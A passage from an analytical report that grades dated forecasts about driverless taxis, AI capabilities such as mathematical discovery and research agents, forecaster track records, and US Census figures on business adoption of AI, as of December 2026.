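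The forecasts that came true were for the next few days or months and were about things Tesla largely controlled, such as starting a production line or sending one car along one route. Those that failed were mostly about how well the software would work on roads in general.

Tesla first carried passengers with no supervisor in the car on 22 January 2026. If that counts as the event Musk had in mind, slippage ratios can be calculated for four of his forecasts.

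| Forecast | Months allowed | Months taken | Slippage ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dec 2015: complete autonomy | 24 | 121 | 5.0 |
| April 2019: robotaxis in service in 2020 | 20 | 81 | 4.0 |
| Jan 2025: unsupervised rides in Austin | 5 | 12 | 2.4 |
| Sept 2025: no safety driver | About 4 | About 4.7 | 1.2 |

This test is generous. Complete autonomy has not arrived, so the 2015 forecast has a ratio of at least 5.5 and rising. Under a stricter test, the last forecast would not be met until all the Austin taxis had lost their monitors. According to *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* (Bonk, 2026), that seemed to have happened by 20 August 2026, which gives a ratio of about 3. Tesla also forecast a million robotaxis, but it had registered 1,958 in Texas by 4 December 2026. Even if its Florida fleet were as large, the total would be under half of one per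 cent of the forecast, six years after the deadline.

The ratios would have fallen even if Musk's judgement had not improved. Someone who said "within a year" every January from 2016 would have been ten times too early at first and almost exactly right in January 2025. The test of whether a forecaster is improving is whether the forecasts change as evidence comes in, and Musk's usual horizon has stayed at one or two years for most of the decade.

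#### "99% confident"

At Tesla's shareholder meeting on 3 December 2026, Musk said he was 99% confident that the company's unsupervised driving would work everywhere on Earth in 2027. *Elon Musk Is "99% Confident" Tesla's Unsupervised Self-Driving Will Work Everywhere* (Ehsan, 2026) describes this as a personal forecast rather than company guidance. Musk also said he would be "shocked" if the software didn't work everywhere, but that its availability would depend on regulators (trend, *Tesla sollen laut Musk 2027 weltweit autonom fahren können*, 2026).

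This forecast is about capability, which makes it hard to grade. If a country forbids driverless cars, nobody can easily show whether a Tesla could have driven itself there. A lenient test might require Tesla to carry passengers without a supervisor in at least one city on every inhabited continent by the end of 2027. A literal test would require its cars to handle monsoon floods, unpaved mountain roads and rush hour in Delhi.

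Because Musk gave a probability, his forecast can be scored. If it fails, his Brier score will be 0.98, close to the worst possible score of 1. His record would justify a probability far below 99%, although Tesla now has driverless cars on public roads, which it did not have when his earlier forecasts failed.

Musk was more cautious minutes later, when a shareholder asked about owning a Cybercab. He replied that it would be dangerous to give everyone the ability to recover stuck cars remotely, and that Tesla had to be careful about expanding. Ehsan adds that Cybercabs run only inside set areas, so an owner cannot drive one elsewhere.

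Even the supervised version is behind Musk's schedule. In January 2026 he expected Europe and China to approve it in February. 刘 reports that nine EU countries had approved it by the third quarter, and that in December Musk still hoped China would approve it that month.

### Other companies' targets

Musk was far from alone. Between 2016 and 2018 several companies set targets that looked just as firm.

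| Company | Target | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Nissan | January 2016: by 2020, cars that cross city junctions without the driver stepping in | Missed. In 2019 it launched hands-off driving on Japanese motorways, with an attentive driver |
| Ford | August 2016: cars with no steering wheel or pedals in a commercial ride service in 2021 | Missed. Argo AI, the developer it had backed, closed in 2022 |
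| Lyft | September 2016: self-driving cars provide most of its rides within five years | Missed. It sold its self-driving unit to a Toyota subsidiary in 2021 |
| General Motors (Cruise) | November 2017: driverless taxis at scale in dense cities in 2019 | Missed. Cruise began charging for driverless rides in 2022, stopped in 2023 and closed in 2024 |
| Waymo | March 2018: up to 20,000 Jaguar taxis, enough for a million trips a day, in the first two years of production, which was to start in 2020 | Missed. It had about 1,500 cars in May 2025 |

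Cruise is the only one of the first four that ever sold driverless rides. The launch took about 55 months instead of the 25 General Motors had allowed, a slippage ratio of 2.2, and the service never reached the scale General Motors had described. Waymo is still growing, but in late 2026 it gave about 71,000 rides a day, 7% of the number it had planned.

The companies set these targets within about two years of one another, which fits the earlier evidence that rivals push each other into bold claims. The timing would also fit an honest mistake that many engineers shared, because image recognition had just improved very quickly.

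The roboticist Rodney Brooks keeps a list of 20 forecasts by executives, which he reviews in Brooks (2026), *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*. Eighteen were due by the end of 2025, and none came true on time. Brooks says none has come true since, but he doesn't count taxis that get remote help. Someone with a looser standard might say that a few came true late.

Waymo's more recent forecasts have done much better. It opened in Austin and Atlanta in 2025, as it had said it would. It then said it would add five American cities in 2026 to reach ten, and in October Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, put the total at 15. Like Musk's successful forecasts, these looked a year ahead or less and concerned the company's own plans. Waymo also had working taxis to extrapolate from, which it did not have in 2018.

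### Where things stand in December 2026

Tesla runs taxis without a supervisor on board in Austin, Dallas, Fort Worth, Houston, San Antonio, Miami, Orlando and Tampa, though in many of these places they cover only part of the city. It has registered 1,958 taxis in Texas, of which 1,224 are Cybercabs and the rest are Model Ys. These are the cars Tesla is allowed to use there, and the number carrying passengers on a given day can be lower.

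The mileage of Tesla's robotaxi fleet has grown quickly. In July, Tesla reported 380,000 miles of paid rides without a monitor, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Tesla’s once-bullish tone on robotaxis shifts* (2026). By early September, it claimed a million unsupervised miles in total (Dow, *Tesla announces Robotaxi has driven 1 million unsupervised miles*, 2026), and by October 3.3 million. On 2 December, it announced 10 million "autonomous" miles, which Kothari, in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, notes may include supervised driving. If they don't, the taxis have averaged more than a million miles a week since October, which is plausible for a fleet growing so fast.

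Tesla's safety report lists no injuries, airbag deployments or collisions with pedestrians or cyclists between 22 January and 18 October 2026, according to 新浪汽车's *特斯拉股东大会* (2026). This is encouraging, but the count is Tesla's own and covers only a few million miles. In October, Musk declared victory over Waymo after Tesla's taxis drove more miles than Waymo's in Austin for one week. Nationally, Waymo was still driving seven times as many miles a week as Tesla, according to Lambert's *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo* (2026).

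Waymo gives more than half a million rides a week, about 357,000 of them in California in September. By its own analysis of 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, its cars had 82% fewer crashes causing injury than comparable human drivers, and 95% fewer causing serious injury or death. In *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026), Bryan Reimer, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, cautions that Waymo keeps changing its software and cars, so the recorded miles partly reflect older versions. Even so, an 82% gap over that distance is much too large to be luck. The remaining doubt is whether the human drivers in the comparison are a fair match.

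Waymo has suspended its driverless freeway rides twice in 2026. On 5 November, three of its cars entered a construction closure on a freeway near San Francisco, and another tried to get around police cars that were holding back traffic. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways as an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo said that nobody was hurt and there were no collisions. It then stopped driverless freeway rides nationwide, as CNA's *Waymo pauses robotaxi rides on US freeways after California ban* (2026) reports. The earlier suspension, from May until late July, was for similar reasons.

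### How Brooks's forecasts did

Brooks published dated forecasts about driverless cars on 1 January 2018, when many people thought them pessimistic. He has graded them every year since. In most of them, he predicted that something would happen "no earlier than" a given year. The table compares his grades with those of a grader who counts cars as driverless even if people help them remotely.

| Forecast | Date | Brooks's verdict | If remote help is acceptable |
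|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis in a major US city, with fixed stops | Not before 2021 | Right | Nearly right: Waymo opened to the public in Phoenix's suburbs in October 2020 |
| Such taxis in ten major US cities | Not before 2025 | Right | Right |
| Such taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | Not before 2028 | Right, called early | Almost certainly right |
| Taxis that stop anywhere, in part of a major city | Not before 2032 | Undecided | Wrong by about eight years |
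| A city closes a sizeable area to human drivers | 2027 to 2031 | Not before 2027: right. By 2031: in "grave danger" | The same |

Brooks was too hopeful about cities closing areas to human drivers, which he now says hardly any city has considered. He was also too hopeful about electric cars, forecasting that they would not reach 30% of American car sales before 2027. In 2025 they made up less than 8.5%. He marks the forecast as correct, because a "no earlier than" forecast holds even if the event never happens. This gives Brooks an advantage over executives, who have to name a date by which something will happen.

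He was too pessimistic about taxis that stop anywhere, and more recently about Tesla. In January 2026 he wrote that Tesla's taxis were "not on a path to becoming a real service" and that a model without a steering wheel was years from realistic deployment. Passengers in Austin began riding in that model, the Cybercab, in September.

calvinfo's *2026 Predictions Scorecard* (2026), a discussion thread on the forum Hacker News, contains the charge that Brooks grades in his own favour. One commenter accused him of "rules lawyering" because he refuses to count Waymo as self-driving. The commenter cited Californian figures from 2024, in which Waymo's test cars drove about 10,000 miles for each time a person had to take control. Another replied that those figures leave out remote help, which companies kept secret. The critic then conceded that a car needing help every 10 to 20 minutes wouldn't deserve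 the name.

The Californian data for 2026 largely settle this. At an average of 20 miles an hour, one assisted stop every 206 miles means one about every ten hours. The count may miss help that a car received while moving, but the rate is still very far from the critic's threshold and from the "every few miles" that Brooks said in January was the general belief.

Brooks argues that executives promised cars that needed no human help, and that he was forecasting when those cars would arrive. This is reasonable, and he is open about the dispute, labelling such cases "hemming and hawing" and leaving his original wording unchanged. But he isn't consistent. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, from mid-2026, he agreed to count taxis with remote help towards the 50 cities, where doing so couldn't hurt his record. If he applied the same rule to his forecast about taxis that stop anywhere,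 he would have to mark it wrong. So the charge is fair for one important forecast, but much less so for his record as a whole, which was far closer to what happened than the executives' forecasts.

### Why the forecasts were too early

A car can handle ordinary traffic for years before it can handle everything else. If a car makes one serious mistake every 10,000 miles, an owner who drives that far in a year would notice one mistake and might well think the software was almost finished. A fleet of 2,000 taxis with the same software, each driving 150 miles a day, would make 30 a day. In a 2017 talk, Musk similarly said that working 99.9% of the time wouldn't be enough to let anyone sleep at the wheel, but he still expected cars to be reliable enough for that in about two years.

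Waymo calls the idea of gradually improving driver assistance until it needs no driver a "false summit", according to *Waymo takes a shot at Tesla's self-driving* (Lambert, 2026). Waymo has an interest in saying so, and Tesla's approach has not failed, since the company has now removed the supervisors from hundreds of taxis. But the metaphor describes the forecasting error well, because each version of Tesla's software was visibly better than the last, and nobody could see from the driver's seat how much improvement was still needed.

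Rare situations can also affect many cars at once, and remote staff may not be able to help them all in time. On 20 December 2025, a power cut turned off traffic lights across San Francisco. Waymo's cars could treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes sent remote staff a request for confirmation. They passed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, the requests piled up, and waiting cars blocked junctions.

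Proving that a driverless car is safe takes far longer than building one that seems safe. About 1.2 people die for every 100 million miles driven on American roads. If a driverless fleet were exactly that dangerous, its chance of covering 250 million miles without a death would be e⁻³, or about 5%. A company would therefore need about 250 million miles without a death to be 95% confident that its cars were safer than average. A hundred test cars, each driving 100,000 miles a year, would take 25 years to cover that distance. Waymo's total passed 250 million miles only in the spring of 2026, about 17 years after Google began the project. Waymo's comparison relies on injuries because they are much more common than deaths, so a company can measure them sooner. A major software change makes the cars' safety partly uncertain again.

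Regulation is the reason executives give most often for delays. Since 2016, Musk has qualified his forecasts with "subject to regulatory approval" or similar wording. In July 2026, Tesla vice-president Lars Moravy attributed the slow expansion to rules that differ from city to city, according to BNN Bloomberg. The rules do differ, but they don't explain the missed dates in Texas, which had allowed driverless cars since 2017. Tesla still put a monitor in its Austin taxis for the first seven months, so the constraint there was the software or Tesla's confidence in it.

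The need to expand city by city mainly surprised Tesla. Before the Austin launch, Musk had contrasted Waymo's slower method with Tesla's "general solution that works anywhere". By July 2026 he and his colleagues were discussing the details of opening in individual cities. Even if its software drives well everywhere, a driverless taxi service needs local depots, cleaners and people to fetch stuck cars. Waymo has also trained more than 25,000 police officers, firefighters and other emergency workers to deal with its vehicles.

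Regulators can also restrict a company's permission to operate after granting it. Hubbard reports that in August 2026 California's utilities regulator gave Waymo permission to operate in 18 counties, including Sacramento and San Diego. Less than three months later, the Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company from freeways.

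## Predictions about what AI models would be able to do

Company leaders' forecasts about AI models have held up better than their forecasts about driverless cars. A taxi has to drive well on nearly every trip, but a system that looks for a mathematical proof can fail thousands of times as long as it succeeds once, because people or software can check the answer. Leaders were about right, and sometimes too cautious, when they predicted that AI would make discoveries. AI that works reliably without supervision has taken longer than they predicted, and none of their forecasts of general intelligence has come true so far.

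The table shows how well-known forecasts had held up as of early December 2026. If a forecast gave a range of dates, it is judged by the latest one. The forecasts are not a random sample.

| Made | Forecast | Deadline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | Musk: AI "smarter than any one human" | End of 2025 | Missed |
| Jan 2025 | Altman: the first AI agents may "join the workforce" | End of 2025 | Late: it happened in programming in 2026 |
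| Jan 2025 | Amodei: AI "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" | End of 2027 | Not yet due |
| Jan 2025 | Altman: AGI will "probably get developed" during Donald Trump's presidency | Jan 2029 | Not yet due, and undecidable without a definition |
| June 2025 | Altman: systems that can "figure out novel insights" will likely arrive | End of 2026 | Met, about seven months early |
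| July 2025 | Eric Schmidt: AI will match world-class mathematicians within about a year | Mid-2026 | Met, or two months late on a stricter test |
| Oct 2025 | OpenAI: an intern-level AI research assistant | Sept 2026 | Met, by OpenAI's own assessment |
| Oct 2025 | OpenAI: a "legitimate AI researcher" | March 2028 | Not yet due |
| Aug 2026 | Musk: AI does "anything digital" at a superhuman level | End of 2027 | Not yet due |

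### Smarter than any one human

In April 2024 Musk guessed that AI would be "smarter than any one human probably around the end of next year". Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of the AI industry, offered to bet a million dollars against it. The investor Damion Hankejh then proposed raising the stake to $10 million, as Marcus recounted in *$10 million says we won’t see human-superior AGI*. Musk never responded. He hadn't specified a test for his forecast, but he would have lost the bet, because at the end of 2025 AI models still couldn't reliably do routine computer tasks that most adults can.

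Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* reports that Musk had repeated the date late in 2024, adding that AI would "100%" exceed the intelligence of all humans combined by 2030. If that forecast is wrong, his Brier score for it will be 1.

On 31 August 2026, Musk gave a new date in a reply to the head of the software company Vercel, writing that AI would be able to do "anything digital" at "a superhuman level by the end of next year" (Free Press Journal, *'AI Will Do Anything Digital At A Superhuman Level By 2027-End'*, 2026). Within a month he was saying "the end of 2027 or 2028" (Mehta, *Elon Musk Says AI Could Master Every Field By 2028*, 2026).

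Marcus (2026) argues in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* that Musk simply pushed the date back from 2025 to 2027 without admitting it. This is mostly fair, but the new claim is also stronger. A system could be smarter overall than any one person and still lose to specialists in their own fields, whereas a system that is superhuman at everything digital would have to beat every specialist who works at a computer. The new forecast is therefore easier to refute, since one digital task that people clearly do better would be enough.

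Amodei's forecast is harder to judge because he has given several versions. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2025, he said flatly that AI would be better than almost all humans at almost all things "by 2026 or 2027". A more cautious written version, quoted on the forum page for *The case for AGI by 2030*, says a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" would arrive "possibly by 2026 or 2027" and "almost certainly no later than 2030". His March 2025 forecast about matching Nobel Prize winners runs to March 2029. If AI falls short of these forecasts, the Davos version can be called wrong at the end of 2027, but the written one can't be until the end of 2030.

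By late 2026 AI had passed almost all humans at mathematics and much of programming, but "almost all things" covers far more than that. One weaker claim by Amodei has probably come true. In 2023 he said that within two or three years a model might seem "basically like a generally well educated human" to somebody who talked to it for an hour. Most users of current chatbots would probably say this has happened, though nobody agreed on a test beforehand.

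Altman has moved in the opposite direction from Musk. In September 2026 he said that a year earlier he had not expected a short path to superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly everything, but that he now thought one was possible. Marcus objected that thirteen months earlier Altman had been saying that GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, could do anything a PhD could. The two statements are compatible, because matching an expert falls far short of superintelligence, but Altman exaggerated what GPT-5 could do at the time.

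### Agents in the workforce

In his January 2025 essay *Reflections*, Altman wrote that AI agents "may" join the workforce that year and "materially change the output of companies". That "may" makes the claim almost impossible to refute, but most readers took it as a forecast. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), an unsigned website that grades prominent predictions, marks it as missed.

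In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines*, the careers charity 80,000 Hours offers an explanation for why AI models improved less broadly than many people expected. When companies trained models to follow instructions, the skill carried over to almost everything users asked for, and many people expected the same when companies trained models to reason. But that training works best where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and coding. During 2025 the models became much better at those subjects but still could not book a flight or organise a real event.

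OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's typical researcher used coding agents only modestly at the start of 2026. Until June, the agents' total running time was shorter than the researchers' total working time. By mid-August, the agents were running for 3.1 working days for every day of human work. If agents joined OpenAI's workforce in June 2026, the forecast took about 17 months to come true instead of 12, a slippage ratio of 1.4. This measure is generous to the forecast, because running time isn't output and few workplaces resemble an AI laboratory.

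### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI set a much more precise target in October 2025. Altman said on a livestream that "we think it is plausible" that OpenAI would have an intern-level AI research assistant by September 2026, according to Ammon News' *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* (2026). The Information reported at the time that the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had made a "very specific prediction". By the deadline, some accounts left out Altman's hedge. Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) reported that he had said OpenAI "would have" one.

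On 6 September 2026 OpenAI said it had met the target. Later that month Altman told developers, "We now have an AI research intern", which became the headline of Constantin (2026). OpenAI defines the intern as a system that can do "well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

The published evidence supports a modest version of the claim. Agents succeeded more often in July than in January on tasks of several lengths. Researchers ran more experiments than ever, though they also had more computing power. Staff posted fewer questions in an internal support channel, apparently because agents were answering them. However, people stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours, and agents did hardly any high-level planning.

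Gear Live points out that OpenAI set the goal, wrote the definition, took the measurements and graded itself. That is a good reason to doubt that the milestone means much for the speed of research. OpenAI itself warns that research probably won't accelerate as much as these figures imply. Self-grading is a weaker reason to doubt that the forecast came true, because a real intern also needs supervision. It is fair to count the forecast as met, though the definition was so loose that OpenAI could hardly have failed.

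OpenAI's March 2028 target, a system that sets its own research questions (Fortune, 2026), will be a better test. Outsiders won't be able to inspect the system, but Gear Live suggests they can see whether better models start to arrive faster.

### Mathematics

The clearest success for optimists came in mathematics, and it surprised most AI researchers. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 people who had published at leading AI conferences were asked when AI would solve an unsolved problem such as a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous questions that each carry a $1 million prize. Their median answer was about 2054 (Todd 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). An AI solved one 21 months after the survey. The forecast implied about 350 months, so the slippage ratio is 0.06.

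In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, an 80-year-old claim about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* quotes the Princeton mathematician Noga Alon calling it "arguably the best known problem" in its subfield. In July, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced that the company's model Claude Fable had found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, an algebra problem dating from 1939. He posted it on a Sunday, and other mathematicians had verified it by the next morning, according to Roytburg (2026), in *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’*.

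On 8 September OpenAI published its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, the Millennium question about whether the equations that describe flowing liquids and gases can break down. It had used thousands of agents, as Conover (2026) describes in *AI may have solved one of math’s biggest puzzles, raising controversy*. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, who had been working on the same equations with Alpöge, disputes how much credit OpenAI deserves. Live Science's *'Predatory behavior'* covers the dispute, which doesn't affect whether the forecast came true. By October, Todd writes, AI had solved hundreds more open problems. In November Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, which he had found with Claude. The community that maintains Lean, a language for writing proofs so that a computer can check every step, certified it the next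 day.

Altman's forecast of novel insights, from his June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*, therefore came true months early. In July 2025 Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, made a bolder forecast, that AI would rival the best mathematicians within about a year. He was also telling audiences that AI was under-hyped, a theme of the interview in The Singju Post's *What Artificial Superintelligence Will Actually Look Like* (2025). Marcus called the mathematics forecast "pure fantasy", according to Todd. A mathematician who writes the blog Silicon Reckoner responded drily in *More thoughts on benchmarks*, reporting from a geometry conference that summer that there was no sign of AI attending the talks.

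Schmidt's forecast that AI would match a great mathematician came true in ten months if the test is solving a famous open problem, or in 14 months, about 1.2 times as long as he predicted, if it is solving a Millennium Problem. He would be wrong only if matching a great mathematician also means choosing the questions and building theories that other people use.

Before 2025 began, Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's reasoning models would solve a Millennium Problem that year, a forecast that *2025 in AI predictions* grades as false. He was about nine months too early, while the median surveyed expert was about 27 years too late. Yet his Brier score is 0.36, and a 5% forecast would have received a better score of 0.0025. Todd gave a 7% chance that it would happen by December 2027 and scores 0.86. The choice of deadline can therefore decide whether optimists or pessimists look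 wrong, since optimists who are slightly early score badly under a strict deadline and pessimists score badly under a generous one.

Critics have mostly questioned the value of the results. Brumfiel (2026), in *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)*, reports mathematicians' complaint that they learned little from OpenAI's solution. This matters because the purpose of mathematics is to explain things as well as settle them, but nobody predicted that AI would provide an explanation.

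Schneier on Security's *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics* (2026) made a stronger claim in August, that models were "nowhere near as capable as experienced academic mathematicians". It discussed Claude's published attempt on the Riemann hypothesis, among other recent work. Three months later, the attempt had become a proof. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson criticises such arguments, describing a "shell game" in which sceptics deny that AI will ever do something, then say nobody doubted it, and then name the next thing. He writes that twenty years ago even his most sceptical colleagues would have treated a solved Millennium Problem as a reason to panic.

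Still, the results in mathematics don't show that forecasts of dependable agents were also right. *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), by the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, reports that OpenAI gave one unreleased model about 4,000 problems and in October posted solutions or progress on 372 of them, or about 9%. That rate is remarkable for research mathematics, but an agent that succeeded that rarely would be useless for booking flights.

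### What other forecasters expected

A leader's forecast is impressive only if other people expected something else. Two large efforts collected outsiders' forecasts in 2025, and their results support different conclusions.

The research group Epoch AI, with two partners, checked 421 people's forecasts of AI's progress during 2025. The forecasts covered five benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems.

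| Benchmark | Best score when they forecast | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning engineering; 1 is a human expert) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing real software faults) | 72% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 73% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 41% |

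Epoch AI concluded that the median forecasts were mostly accurate, but two of the five were more than ten points too low. Epoch had called the OSWorld forecast fairly close before correcting the result from 66% to 73%. The forecasters judged their own uncertainty well. The ranges they were 80% sure of contained the right answer 70% to 87% of the time, depending on the benchmark.

The respondents were unusual. Most had found the survey through AI Digest, a website that follows AI progress, and half of the group expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2030. Following the field closely seems to have helped their accuracy, but those who expected such machines soonest were no more accurate than the rest.

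The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, runs a broader panel. Each month it questions computer scientists, economists, people in the industry, members of the public and "superforecasters", who have excellent records of predicting events such as elections and wars. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports the early results, which Gizmodo used to contrast the experts' caution with executives' hype. A year later, the experts seem to compare less favorably with the executives than they did then.

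Todd sat on the panel and published his own answers. In August 2025 he forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, which was more optimistic than most of the panel. The best score was 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, he forecast 23% by the end of 2026, also well above average, but AI reached 53% by the end of 2025. Most panellists expected that by the end of 2026 AI would be able to complete tasks that take a skilled person three hours 80% of the time, and it could do so by April.

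The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that, in a survey run from late April to early May 2026, both experts and superforecasters gave higher estimates of AI's impact than they had nine months earlier. Readers of the institute's *Introducing LEAP* found that the institute had misreported one question, which asked panellists to predict one another's judgements rather than events, and the institute corrected the error.

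### Todd's verdict on company leaders

Todd's October 2026 review of the previous 18 months of forecasts found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI progress the most. It found that AI experts had done better but had still expected progress to be too slow, and that mostly only company leaders had been too optimistic. The leaders' error was small, because what they said would happen in six months tended to happen in six to 18 months, a slippage ratio between 1 and 3.

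The dated forecasts in this section can be roughly checked. Amodei forecast that AI would soon write 90% of code, counted in the broadest way at his own company.

| Forecast | Months allowed | Months taken | Slippage ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman: novel insights | 19 | 11 | 0.6 |
| OpenAI: research intern | 11 | 10 | 0.9 |
| Schmidt: mathematics | 12 | 10 or 14 | 0.8 or 1.2 |
| Altman: agents, at OpenAI | 12 | 17 | 1.4 |
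| Amodei: 90% of code | 6 | 11 to 14 | 1.8 to 2.3 |
| Musk: smarter than any one human | 21 | 32 so far | At least 1.5 |

Todd's rule fits, and some forecasts did better than it allows. But the rule is lenient, since Musk's forecast would still fit if it came true as late as mid-2029. The review also covers too short a period to test the most important forecasts. A 2025 prediction about 2028 can't be judged yet, so the leaders' record consists of short-range forecasts about code and tests and leaves out long-range forecasts of general intelligence.

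Todd's evidence about the other forecasters relies heavily on benchmarks. Three of the panel questions he discusses concern test scores or similar measures, which tend to rise together. If overall progress is faster than forecasters expected, they will be wrong on all three at once, so three misses are hardly more informative than one. The experts did much better on questions about ordinary work. Most expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the figure was 5.7%. Most also expected no large effect on employment or national income by now, and Todd agrees that they were right. The main exception is revenue, which exceeded almost everyone's forecast.

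He also has a stake in finding that the hype was roughly accurate. In March 2025 he argued that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and readers accused him of falling for executives' hype, so the finding vindicates him. He co-founded 80,000 Hours, which encourages people to work on the risks of advanced AI. However, he publishes his failures, including the 7% chance he gave for a Millennium Problem, which he calls "woefully off", and says that both of his formal forecasts that missed were much too slow. The benchmark results are public, so anyone can check that part of his case.

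AI Forecast Ledger reached nearly the opposite conclusion from a different sample. It had settled five of its 11 forecasts, and only one had come true, a gold medal for AI at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The site logs the "loudest" predictions, which are likely to be the most extreme. One of its four misses is Hinton's decade-old remark about radiologists. Its tally dates from 4 September 2026, four days before the Navier–Stokes result. Neither sample is representative, but Todd's questions at least had answers fixed in advance.

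### Marcus and Zitron

Marcus deserves credit for making specific predictions. He was right about Musk's 2025 deadline, and he correctly predicted that by the end of 2025 no single system would pass more than four of the ten challenges he had set with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher. In September 2026 he wrote that the number of challenges AI had solved was still "approximately zero". He also pointed out that models make things up in ways that careful people don't, and that they haven't written a novel worthy of a Pulitzer Prize.

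AI systems' tendency to invent facts is a serious objection to any forecast that they will work unsupervised. The count of "approximately zero" is more doubtful. One of the ten challenges is to turn ordinary written proofs into a form that a computer can check. AI systems have now done this for several major results, although Marcus asked for a system that could handle any proof. He was also wrong about Schmidt's forecast, which he dismissed as firmly as Musk's. Someone who rejects every bold prediction will usually be right, because most of them fail, but will miss the exceptions.

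Ed Zitron, a writer who runs a public relations firm, has gone much further than Marcus. *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record*, by the programmer Dan Luu, found that almost every prediction of his that could be settled had failed. Zitron argued in 2024 that models' false statements were already as rare as they would get, so performance had peaked. In January 2026 he said models were "basically the same as they were a year ago", but over that year the best FrontierMath score had risen from 24% to 41%. He also wrote that Google's target of 500 million users for its Gemini assistant was so unrealistic that Google's chief executive should lose his job, but Gemini reached 750 million.

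Luu's method has weaknesses, most of which Luu admits. ChatGPT compiled the list of predictions, one tired person graded them, and the post probably contains errors. Luu also left out predictions that were almost certain to come true. Zitron had said, for example, that OpenAI would either collapse or raise much more money, and it raised the money. Counting such predictions would improve Zitron's hit rate without showing anything about his judgement. So many of Zitron's predictions failed, and he was so certain of some of them, that better grading would be unlikely to make his record good.

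Luu compares Zitron, who kept forecasting no progress, to the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who kept forecasting extremely fast progress. Each could replace a failed prediction with a similar one about a later date. Marcus makes the same complaint about Musk. Luu noticed that Zitron began to attach fewer dates to his predictions after a run of failures. Musk still names the year, so his predictions are easier to check.

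## Predictions about business use and productivity

Most of the forecasts discussed so far came from leaders of companies that build AI. AI's effect on the economy depends more on their customers, whose executives also forecast how soon their own firms will use AI and what they will gain from it. These executives have been nearly right about their firms' use of AI a few months ahead. They also expect productivity gains about five times as large as those they have seen so far, but that forecast can't be checked until the end of 2028.

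Checking forecasts about business use of AI requires a measure of adoption. At the end of 2025, careful surveys put adoption in the United States anywhere from 18% to 78%, largely because they measured different things.

### The Census Bureau's count

The US Census Bureau asks businesses about AI every two weeks in its Business Trends and Outlook Survey. It sends the questions to 200,000 firms at a time from a sample of 1.2 million, so each firm gets them about once every 12 weeks. In late 2025 about 20,000 firms, or roughly one in ten, answered each round, according to Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a note for the Federal Reserve. About a tenth of those that answered said they didn't know whether they used AI.

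Between December 2025 and May 2026, 17% to 20% of firms said they had used AI in the previous two weeks, according to the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users*. The latest figure, for the two weeks to 1 November 2026, is 25.0%, according to *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a table of the Census results by the consultancy Kent Applied.

| Period | What Census asked about | Firms using AI |
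|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | AI in producing goods or services | 3.7% |
| Autumn 2025 | The same | About 10% |
| Two weeks to 16 November 2025 | AI in any business function | 17.3% |
| Two weeks to 28 June 2026 | The same | 21.7% |
| Two weeks to 4 October 2026 | The same | 24.6% |
| Two weeks to 18 October 2026 | "Super Intelligence" in any business function | 24.2% |
| Two weeks to 1 November 2026 | The same | 25.0% |

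The jump in November 2025 came mostly from a change in the question. Census had been asking whether a firm used AI "in producing goods or services", which left out simple tasks such as drafting emails. From 17 November it asked about AI "in any of its business functions". Willison (2026) prints both versions in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*. A furniture maker that used AI only in its accounts department could answer no to the first question and yes to the second. Allen's figures by industry fit this explanation. When the wording changed, reported use rose by 159% among manufacturers but by only 47% among professional firms such as law firms and consultancies.

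The Census Bureau also collected no data during the federal government shutdown, from 1 October to 13 November 2025, according to its *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Methodology V6*. The question's wording changed at the same point, so nobody can separate the effect of the new question from real growth. A chart that joins the two series shows adoption rising by about three-quarters in two months, which almost certainly didn't happen.

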